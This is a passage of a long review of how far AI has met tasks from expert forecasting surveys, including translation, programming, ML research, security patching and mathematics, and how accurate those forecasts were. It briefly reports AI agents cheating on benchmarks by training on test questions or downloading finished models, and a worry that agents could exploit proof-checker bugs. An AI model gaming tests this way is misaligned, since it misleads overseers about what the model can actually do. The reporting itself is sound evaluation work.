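The second step is to translate the text without any translated examples. Words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts across languages. In most languages, for example, the word for "bread" turns up near the words for "eat" and "bake". A network trained on many languages can use these patterns to match a new language to the others. It can then improve by translating a sentence into English and back and comparing the result with the original. Google used such methods to add 24 languages to Google Translate in May 2022 without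 translated examples. The pictures in a film would provide further clues, for example when a character points at a dog and names it.

This works best when the new language is related to a familiar one, and much less well for an isolated language. Film dialogue is also a narrow sample of any language.

Nobody seems to have tried the whole subtitle task under the survey's conditions, and there is little reason to. A company that wants to translate a real language uses every dictionary, website and bilingual text it can find. Researchers have also found ways to manage with far less speech. Meta's Omnilingual ASR, released in November 2025, transcribes over 1,600 languages and can be extended to others with a few recorded examples. Since the survey item sets no standard of quality, a leading lab could probably do the task within a year, at least for a language with known relatives.

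### Two tasks with later dates

The survey's 3D task is to watch a short video of a scene and produce a realistic video of it from a substantially different angle, such as along another path through the same house. Its 50% date is January 2028. Levermore counted it as met in 2023 but labeled it "Generate video from a photograph", which is a different task.

Gaussian splatting, a method published in 2023, comes closer. It represents a room as millions of soft, coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce each frame of the video. A program can then show the blobs from any position. The method leaves holes where the camera never looked, which newer systems fill with plausible detail. That detail may be wrong, such as a bookcase where there was a wardrobe, but the item requires only that the video be realistic. AI has demonstrated this and has probably met the item already, at least two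 years early, though long walks through unseen rooms are harder.

The other task has a 50% date of January 2033. The system gets one document that exists in both English and a newly discovered language, and must then translate another text into English to the standard of a team of human experts. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences for Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated almost as well as a person who had studied the same material, though the gap was wider when translating into English.

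A grammar book explains far more than a bilingual document would, but that probably didn't make the task much easier. Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit came from the book's translated examples, which are all that a bilingual document contains, and hardly any from its explanations. AI has not met this item, because one student is a lower standard than a team of experts. But the result came nine years before the forecast date, and models have improved greatly since.

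## Programming and machine-learning research tasks that came early

AI also did most of the survey's tasks in programming and machine-learning research, the respondents' own work, earlier than they had forecast. Two of the seven tasks date from the 2016 survey. The other five were new in 2023, and all five require the AI to work without further human input once it has its instructions.

| Task | 50% date | When AI met it | Years early |
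|---|---|---|---|
| Write Python for simple algorithms from examples | August 2024 | 2021–2023 | One to three |
| Learn to sort lists far longer than those in training | August 2022 | By 2023 if the AI may write a program, otherwise unclear | Roughly on time |
| Build a website that takes payments | By 2028 | Probably 2025 | Up to three |
| Fine-tune an open language model | By 2028 | 2025 or earlier | About three |
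| Find and patch a flaw in widely used software | Early 2030s | 2025 | Five to eight |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 2035 | Probably feasible in 2026, but not fully shown | About nine |
| Do a study and write a conference-quality paper | 2042 | Demonstrated, and probably feasible in 2026 for some questions | Up to 16 |

The first two dates come from the 2016 survey and the others from the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues gave no number for the security task, but it comes last on their chart among the 33 tasks respondents expected within ten years.

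### Two tasks about sorting

The Python item requires "concise, efficient, human-readable Python code" for simple algorithms like quicksort. Quicksort picks one number from a list, moves the smaller numbers before it and the larger ones after it, then does the same to each part. The system gets only a definition of a sorted list and several examples of lists being sorted this way, so it has to infer the method.

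OpenAI's Codex, from July 2021, was the first model to write short Python programs fairly well. Chen and colleagues tested it on 164 small problems, and it solved 28.8% on its first attempt, while GPT-3 had solved none. Quicksort is a standard textbook algorithm, so writing it on request was easy for such a model. By March 2023, GPT-4 could very probably recognise quicksort from examples, though nobody seems to have published this exact test. A stricter judge might also object that these models were trained on thousands of copies of quicksort, but current models write working code for problems that are new to them.

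Respondents in 2022 and 2023 still predicted a future date for the Python task, even though programmers had been paying for an assistant based on Codex since June 2022. In 2023 they expected it sooner than any of the other 38 tasks. The survey could not produce a past date, which partly explains the future dates, and the fixed-years framing makes this problem worse. Someone who thought AI could already write quicksort would give a 100% chance for 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone who expected success in nine years could give the same answers, so the fitted curve could cross 50% long after the survey.

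The other sorting task is to learn to sort lists "much larger than in any training set used", without being given the form of the solution. A network trained on lists of ten numbers often learns shortcuts that fail on lists of a hundred. In 2019 Pierrot and colleagues presented AlphaNPI, which learned by trial and error to sort lists and then handled much longer ones. But they had supplied a hierarchy of smaller operations, such as comparing two neighbours and swapping them, which arguably reveals the form of the solution. The method it learned was also too slow to meet the task's requirement for efficiency.

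A language model that is allowed to write and run a sorting program can sort a list of almost any length, so by that standard AI could do this task as soon as it could do the Python one. Respondents were probably thinking of a network that sorts the list itself, since they expected this task to take longer than the payment website. Few researchers now have a reason to build such a network.

### A payment website and a fine-tuned model

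The website must include "the frontend, backend, and secure payment integration". Most small sites let a payment company handle card details. When a customer clicks "buy", the site's server looks up the price and asks the payment company for a checkout page. After the customer pays, the company sends the server a signed confirmation, and the server checks the signature before releasing the goods. A site can look finished and still be insecure if, for example, its server accepts the price sent by the customer's browser, because the customer can then change £50 to 50p.

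Security was the weak point in early 2025. In BaxBench, a test with 392 tasks of writing server software from a specification, the best model produced a working program 62% of the time, and the researchers could break into about half of the working programs. Models have improved a lot since, and a web developer can build a simple payment site in a day or two. Payment companies also provide fake card numbers for testing, so an AI agent can test the whole purchase process and try to defraud its own site. The task was very probably feasible by the end of 2025, though there seems to be no published trial of this exact task. A person would still have to open the merchant account, but that can reasonably count as part of the "set of specifications" that the machine receives.

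The fine-tuning item is easier. From a one-sentence description, the machine must download an open language model and train it further until it does better on "some predetermined benchmark metric". PostTrainBench, by Rank and colleagues, gave agents ten hours on one graphics processor to improve small open models. The best agent, working alone, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The companies' own fine-tuned versions averaged 51.1%, but the survey requires only an improvement. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or downloading an already fine-tuned model. The better runs improved the models without cheating, so AI has met this item as worded.

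People still work alongside the agents when they want the best result. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave participants eight hours each to speed up a fine-tuning script with AI help. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

### Finding and patching a security flaw

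The AI must "find and patch a security flaw" in an open-source project with more than 100,000 users. An agent typically searches the code for suspicious places, such as where the program copies data without checking that it fits. It then builds an input meant to trigger the fault and runs the program under a tool that stops it when a memory error occurs. A crash confirms the flaw. After changing the code, the agent reruns that input and the project's ordinary tests.

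In October 2024, a year after the survey, Google's Big Sleep agent found a memory flaw in SQLite, a database program on billions of devices, but SQLite's developers wrote the fix. The American defence research agency DARPA tested both finding and patching in August 2025, at the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams' systems worked without human help on real open-source code. They found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task.

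This meets the item, including the ban on human input, at least five years early. Companies still usually have people check fixes before sending them to real projects. Google DeepMind's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes by October 2025, all reviewed by people first. That caution is sensible, because a volunteer can spend an afternoon checking a mistaken report that took an agent almost no effort to write. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 after receiving a large number of bogus AI-written reports.

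### How long a task AI can finish

METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. The length is how long a skilled person with little background in the project would need, so it measures difficulty and not how long the AI runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the researchers pay professionals to do most of the tasks, let each model attempt them, and fit a logistic curve, which can be written as

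P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks. If h is 40 hours and β is 0.86, the model succeeds on 50% of 40-hour tasks and 80% of 8-hour ones.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, complete software and research tasks that take a person about a working week, citing The Information on METR's November results. The length of the tasks models can complete, known as their time horizon, is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Even specialists have underestimated this growth. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January that the time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that this was clearly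 too cautious by March, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

The exact figures are uncertain. The range for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, before METR added longer ones this autumn. The figures also depend on how METR treats cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 if it excluded those runs, and over 270 if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

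The same proportional increase in time horizon is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, it rises steadily with each multiplication of task length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which makes the recent growth more impressive than the earlier growth.

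### Why long tasks on a computer came early

Programming mistakes rarely last, because tests show within seconds or minutes that a change has broken something, and the agent can restore yesterday's version of the whole project with one command. Errors are therefore less likely to ruin a week of programming than the arithmetic for the LEGO robots suggests, even though the work involves thousands of steps.

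Failed attempts are also cheap. If each attempt has a chance p of success and a test identifies the good ones, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% at least once when Chen and colleagues let it try each problem 100 times. If every problem had been equally hard, 100 attempts would have solved nearly all of them, so some problems were beyond Codex however often it tried. Still, a robot would also look much more capable if it got 100 tries at placing each LEGO brick and the LEGO model was restored after each failure. Labs also use the same tests to train their models.

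Agents succeed less often when nobody has written a test in advance. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures for work its staff assigned to agents. The agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. By this measure, agents succeed half the time on tasks of around three hours, rather than a week.

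The gap is wider at higher reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons for 80% success. One estimate, extrapolated from general benchmark scores, gave the best models in September a horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which must therefore be about 12 minutes. The ratio falls to 33 when Naam compares the same models on both measures. Some of the gap probably exists because some tasks people assign at work are impossible. If a quarter of them were, even a perfect agent would never reach 80%. But impossible tasks are unlikely to account for a factor of 33.

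### Replicating a paper

In the replication task, an AI must repeat a study from a leading machine-learning conference to the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge. Entrants test a paper's central claims and write a report on which ones they could reproduce. They may reuse the paper's original code, which makes the work much easier.

CORE-Bench, a benchmark from Princeton, gives an AI agent the code and data from 90 papers. The agent must install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the results. In September 2024, the best agent solved 21% of the hardest version. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 95%, after the organisers corrected mistakes in the automatic grading.

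OpenAI's PaperBench withholds the original code, so the agent must write all its code from the paper's text. The benchmark covers 20 papers and awards partial credit on 8,316 separate requirements. When it came out in April 2025, the best agent scored 21%. On three of the papers, people who held or were studying for machine-learning doctorates scored 41% after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 model scored 27%. The models tested date from 2024, when METR's horizon was around an hour or less, so these scores are a poor guide to what today's models can do.

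AI can therefore rerun a study without help, which covers much of what the challenge requires. Nobody seems to have submitted full reports written by current agents to the challenge's reviewers. A leading lab has the computing power that many papers require and could probably meet the challenge within a year.

### Writing a paper that a conference would accept

In the last task, the machine is given "a one sentence description of a research question". It must do a study that helps answer the question and write a paper good enough for a leading machine-learning conference.

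*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that chooses an idea, runs the experiments and writes the manuscript. One of its papers passed the first round of review at a conference workshop in 2025. The system's makers at the company Sakana AI had picked three papers to submit from a larger batch, and the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. At that rate, three ordinary human papers would have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance. Sakana withdrew the paper after review, as agreed beforehand, and judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

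A stronger case followed that May, when the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics accepted a paper by Zochi, a system from the start-up Intology. The conference accepts roughly a fifth of submissions. According to Intology, people made the figures, fixed the formatting and checked the work before submitting it, so the paper still had some human input, though only light editing.

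The largest experiment so far used no human editing, but also no human reviewers. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave a Google system 107 problems from recent conference papers. The system set up the best existing method, proposed and tested improvements, and revised its draft in response to simulated reviewers. Nam and colleagues report that it beat the published result on 86 problems, by 25% on average. They reran the code to confirm the numbers, and all 1,814 references were real.

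Two automated reviewers rated the papers above the average for papers accepted at recent conferences. One was the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes "cannot be trusted in isolation". A system that revises its papers to score well with simulated reviewers will also tend to score well with automated ones. The number of papers on display, 86, equals the number of successes, so the ratings may leave out the problems on which the system failed.

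Conference decisions are also noisy. In 2021, NeurIPS sent some of its submissions to two separate committees, and each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If each of a system's papers had a 10% chance of acceptance, the system would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted from 20 submissions. "Could be accepted" is therefore a lower standard than it sounds, especially for a lab that can afford hundreds of attempts.

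The item also covers research questions of any kind, which makes it harder. ScientistTwo's problems came with a score to beat, but many good papers are about why something happens, and someone has to decide which experiment would settle that. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, were "borderline above the bar", while models from a year ago were clearly below it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

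AI has done this task in demonstrations, and a leading lab could probably have AI do it now for questions where the goal is to improve a measurable result, but this is doubtful for other questions. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction, while people still choose which ideas to pursue. The company hopes to have an automated researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Even if it arrives a decade late, that will be before the survey's date of 2042.

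## Mathematics tasks that came decades early

The two mathematics tasks in the 2016 survey, matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition and routinely proving publishable theorems, had some of the latest forecast dates. The 2023 survey added a third task, solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem without "more input from humans". The Clay Mathematics Institute named the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. AI has had a large part in solving two of them since September.

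| Task | 50% date, 2016 survey | 50% date, 2023 survey | Main result | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam entrants | March 2050 | by 2033 | All 12 problems of the 2025 contest solved | 24 |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems, including choosing them | October 2059 | 2045 | Results on 372 groups of open problems, October 2026 | 33, except for choosing the theorems |
| Solve a Millennium Prize problem or similar | not asked | 2050 | Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | 24 |
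| Write down the equations of a virtual world | March 2031 | about 2035 | Success in simple simulated worlds | Probably at least four |

### The Putnam competition

The Putnam is an annual contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. Contestants have six hours to solve 12 problems, worth 10 points each, and must write full proofs. The median score is often in single digits.

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek announced that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's problems, with human experts marking the answers. The best student had scored 90. But solutions had been online for almost a year, so the model might have seen some of them in training.

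The contest of 6 December 2025 was a cleaner test, because several systems attempted it soon after the problems came out. AxiomProver, from the start-up Axiom, solved all 12 problems, though it took longer than the six hours students get on some of them. Numina-Lean-Agent, which uses the general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.5, also solved all 12. ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 within nine hours. All three wrote proofs that a computer could check, which left little room for lenient marking.

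AI has met the survey item as worded, because 12 out of 12 is a perfect score and the item doesn't mention a time limit. A stricter judge might insist on a six-hour limit, but that is unlikely to be an obstacle for the models that were solving open research problems ten months later.

### How a computer checks a proof

Those systems used Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. It is the most popular such language among mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026). Taylor uses it mainly because its library, Mathlib, already contains so much mathematics.

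A Lean file states a theorem and then gives the steps of a proof. Suppose the theorem is that for every whole number n there is a larger one. The proof gives n + 1 as the larger number and uses a rule from the library to show that n + 1 > n. If any step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, Lean rejects the file. Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that this is much stricter than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

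A small program called the kernel does the final check. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, and people using AI found several such bugs this year. Some users worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, has not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to, but wrote a new checker, con-leche, as a safeguard. It comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem.

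A bigger risk is that the theorem in the file isn't the one people think it is. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless version that allows zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts that version as a meaningful statement, but nobody could prove it. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because it will have a valid proof.

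Some theorems are long even to state. Axiom's system has proved the classification of finite simple groups, which took human mathematicians thousands of pages to prove. To be sure that the system proved the right statement, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully.

### How models learn from checkable answers

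A program that can recognise a correct proof can also help train a model to write one. In 2022, OpenAI described a language model that had learned to write Lean steps, including steps that required it to invent terms such as the n + 1 above.

In one common method, the model makes k attempts at the same problem. The checker gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The advantage of attempt i is

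Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k) / k

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the attempts don't change the model, so a lab needs a large supply of hard problems that the model can sometimes solve. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, trained on millions of statements that another model had translated from ordinary mathematical language into Lean.

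A proof in English is harder to mark automatically, because a faulty argument can still end with the right answer. DeepSeek dealt with this by training one model to grade proofs and rewarding another for writing proofs that got high grades. OpenAI has published little about how it trained the model behind its 2026 results, so it is only an inference that similar methods produced them.

Lean also helps after a model has found a proof, because AI can now translate very long arguments into Lean. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena blog, began a project with five years of funding to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents formalised a proof in eleven days. According to Anthropic, people sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The result was 13 million lines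 long, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory while checking it.

### Hundreds of open problems

The theorem-proving task is much harder than the Putnam. A machine must "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top journals would publish, and the task includes "generating the theorems to prove".

AI results of roughly this standard became frequent in the summer of 2026. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about polynomials. A colleague had suggested the problem, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Around the start of August, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems on which the main result had not advanced for at least ten years. Each solution cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many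 other problems it had spent that much on without success.

OpenAI was more open about its failures in October, when it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems, none of which anyone had solved before. Each result took, on average, as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

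OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in October 2026. None of the three had Lean code, while about 45% of the full set did. Of the 290 theorems with code, Xena counts about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

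Many of the 372 results are presumably too minor for a top journal. But the *Annals of Mathematics*, perhaps the most prestigious, publishes only a few dozen papers a year, so if one result in ten was good enough, the release would roughly match its annual output. The survey item also sets its standard by what top journals would publish "today", meaning when respondents answered, so that standard applies even if journals now raise theirs because AI has made theorems easier to produce.

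#### Who chose the theorems

OpenAI's staff supplied the 4,000 problems, so the October release doesn't meet the condition that the AI generate the theorems itself. That condition requires more than working on problems other people posed, as human mathematicians often do.

The best evidence on this point is a smaller result from August, when Anthropic asked an internal version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Claude couldn't prove it, but improved a lower bound in a related question from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. The percentages are apparently the share of the relevant points, called zeros, proven to obey the hypothesis. Anthropic calls the theorem an "unintended byproduct" of the request, and reports that Claude volunteered to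 write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate it.

A model has chosen and proved a worthwhile theorem at least once, though it started from a famous question that people had given it. Generating new theorems is much easier than generating ones an editor would want. A lab could have a model propose thousands of conjectures, try to prove them all, and rank the proven ones by how interesting they are, but it is unclear how good the ranking would be. AI has met the proving part of this item, 33 years before the 2016 forecast's date and 19 years before the 2023 one. The whole item is probably feasible, but no lab has shown a model doing it routinely.

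### Two Millennium Prize problems

Before this year, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, the Poincaré conjecture. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to another, which concerns whether a fluid flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth under the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a counterexample, in which a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex. The vortex shrinks and stretches, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time while its total energy stays finite.

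About 10,000 AI agents worked together on the proof and found it around 88 hours after the first ones started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a Lean version, which gave mathematicians confidence in the result, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is

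ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians can extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only at points whose real part is exactly ½. This would limit how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate is off by about 130. The hypothesis implies that the error there is at most about 550, and it implies a similar limit for numbers too large for anyone to count up to.

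Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) reports that Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean with no accompanying paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Independent mathematicians still certified it within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several independent checkers, including con-leche, accepted every step.

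Another proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 940-page human-written draft by Alessandro Masullo, appeared on the same day. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. If they had found none, experts would still have had to follow the usual process of reading it for months before they could trust it.

#### How much people contributed

For both Millennium Prize results, the models received more than the problem itself. OpenAI's staff started after hearing a rumour that two of the problems had been solved. They told some groups of agents to aim for a proof and others to aim for a disproof. When nearly 100 agents solved a simpler problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used OpenAI's Codex software to collect the groups' best ideas and share them.

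The agents also built on human work. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach the agents used. That hardly counts against them, because any human solver would have read the same papers.

The Riemann proof involved far more human input. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge worked with Claude for months, first on a simpler version of the problem and then in a setting where two ideas might fit together, but credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the work. Under the survey's wording, the proof is a joint achievement rather than a machine's.

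Navier–Stokes is therefore better evidence for this item than the more famous Riemann hypothesis. On a strict reading it also falls short, because people kept intervening after the agents started. But according to OpenAI, the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, and software could have moved agents between problems and shared their ideas. A lab could surely automate that within a year, so the task was very probably feasible by September 2026, 24 years before its 50% date.

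### The equations of a virtual world

The remaining task is closer to physics. After spending time in a virtual world, the machine must write down "the differential equations governing that world in symbolic form". The survey's example is a game engine where Newton's laws hold exactly and the machine can do experiments.

The forecast date was about four years later in the 2023 survey than in the 2016 one, but it appears slightly earlier than the 2022 forecast in the chart by Grace and colleagues.

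Part of the task was already possible when the first survey went out. A method called SINDy, published in 2016, takes measurements of a moving system and looks for a short equation that fits them. For a falling ball with height x and upward speed v, it might start with

dv/dt = a₀ + a₁v + a₂v² + a₃x

and search for values of the coefficients that match the data while keeping as many as possible at zero. Without air resistance, it would find a₀ = −9.8 and drop the other terms, which leaves the law of constant gravity. If the air slowed the ball, a₁ or a₂ would stay in the equation as well.

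SINDy needs a person to choose the quantities and candidate terms, and it doesn't design experiments. A language model can do all of that, but its training data contains Newton's laws thousands of times, so it could just recite them. NewtonBench, a 2025 test, therefore changes the laws of physics in its simulations and lets the model choose its own experiments. The best models recovered many of the altered laws, but did worse when the equations were complicated or the measurements noisy.

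The survey's example is probably feasible now, at least four years ahead of the 2016 forecast. A current model could write a program to track the ball, run experiments and fit the equations. Working out unfamiliar laws from video of a crowded world would be much harder, because the machine must first discover which quantities matter. There seems to be no published test of that.

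## What separates the late tasks from the early ones

The researchers' forecasts were too early for some tasks and too late for others. Robots still can't fold clothes at a shop worker's pace, almost five years after the date by which the researchers gave them a 50% chance of doing so. AI matched the best Putnam entrants 24 years before the 50% date for that task. Some misses are expected with 50% forecasts, so it helps to know how the forecasts did overall before looking for a pattern.

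### The score in 2023

Forecasters often grade probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

B = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. For poker, respondents who named years gave a median of 5.5 years for a 90% chance. AI had managed it by then, so the penalty is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. Laundry had a 50% chance over the same period and AI failed, which costs (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, and random answers average 0.33.

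In March 2023 Levermore scored all 32 tasks from the 2016 survey this way. AI had done 10 of them, while the researchers had expected about 9, and the score was 0.21. Multiplying every forecast time by 1.5 would have given a score of 0.26 or 0.27 (the assessment gives both), and dividing by 1.5 would have given 0.29. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, the score was 0.31.

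Levermore concluded that the researchers had judged the general pace well and had some idea which areas would move fastest, but the evidence about areas is thin. The 0.31 came from a single shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles of Levermore's table is about 0.27. A forecaster who knew only that 10 of the 32 tasks would happen could have answered 31% for every task and also scored 0.21.

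Levermore cautions that some verdicts were judgement calls, that labs may have had successes they didn't disclose, and that skill at short-range forecasts may not carry over to long-range ones. The method also rounded each forecast down to 10%, 50% or 90%, which Levermore thought unfair to the researchers, but the rounding sometimes helped them too. Telephone banking counted as a 10% forecast, although the researchers gave it even odds within six years, only six months past the cut-off. Drawing straight lines between each task's three points instead gives 0.22, so the rounding hardly matters.

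### The count in December 2026

AI has now met 12 of the 21 due tasks as worded, if three probable cases count.

| Kind of task | Due | Met as worded, or probably | Tried but not met | Not properly tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, speech and vision | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Games | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Programming and sorting | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Handling objects | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Telephone banking | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
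| **Total** | **21** | **12** | **4** | **5** |

The probable cases are reading aloud, explaining a machine's moves, and sorting long lists. Sorting counts only if the AI may write a program. The four failures are laundry, LEGO, telephone banking and Angry Birds. The untested tasks are StarCraft from video, both Atari tasks, recognising an object from one image, and translation learned from subtitled films.

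The forecasts gave each due task at least an even chance of success by now, which implied at least 11 successes, so the actual count of 12 is about right. The count would probably be higher under the surveys' own test, which is whether a task is feasible within a year. Four of the five untested tasks probably are, and a leading lab that started today would very probably master Angry Birds and more likely than not master bank calls. Laundry and LEGO would be the only due tasks that look out of reach, with 20-minute Atari uncertain.

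AI does far fewer of the tasks robustly, probably five: playing poker, writing simple Python programs, sorting by program, writing history essays and answering questions with no settled answer. Translation, transcription and web answers don't qualify because the systems still make odd mistakes that a person would have to catch.

Of the 11 tasks from 2016 that are not yet due, AI has met the Putnam task and the 5 km run, except that nobody has staged the race. It has probably also met the task of filming a scene from a new angle. Another five are probably feasible, but nobody has demonstrated them: writing a hit song, imitating a particular artist, writing a best-selling novel, finding the equations that govern a virtual world, and proving theorems that the AI also chooses. Among the seven tasks added in 2023, AI has fine-tuned a model and patched a security flaw, and four more are at least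 partly feasible. The exception is wiring a new house, the only physical task of the seven. Grace and colleagues report that respondents put it 17 years away.

The forecast dates ranked individual tasks poorly, which the overall count doesn't show. In 2016, researchers expected AI to do the four tasks it still fails in 6.3 years on average, and the 12 it has since done in 8.1 years. They were also too confident. For nine tasks, the median answer gave at least a 90% chance of success within ten years. About eight of those should have been met by mid-2026, but AI has met only four as worded. Two of the other five haven't been tested.

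### Data and checking

Many roboticists blame the delay on a shortage of data. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) predicts that the speed of future advances will depend partly on the supply of high-quality training data. Language models learned from text people had already written for other purposes, and Whisper learned from audio on the web. Nobody had a reason to record the joint angles and grip forces of people folding shirts, so robotics companies have to pay for every hour of demonstrations. The data explanation fits the laundry task well.

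A shortage of data doesn't explain the difficulty of Angry Birds, where a program can generate as many levels and shots as needed. There was also no archive of robots running fast, but engineers produced the experience in simulation. A shortage of real data therefore seems to matter mainly where simulation is poor, as it is for crumpled cloth. In telephone banking, models have had plenty of conversation to learn from, and many banks record their calls. But recordings matched with the operator's commands may be scarce, and banks have good reason to keep them private.

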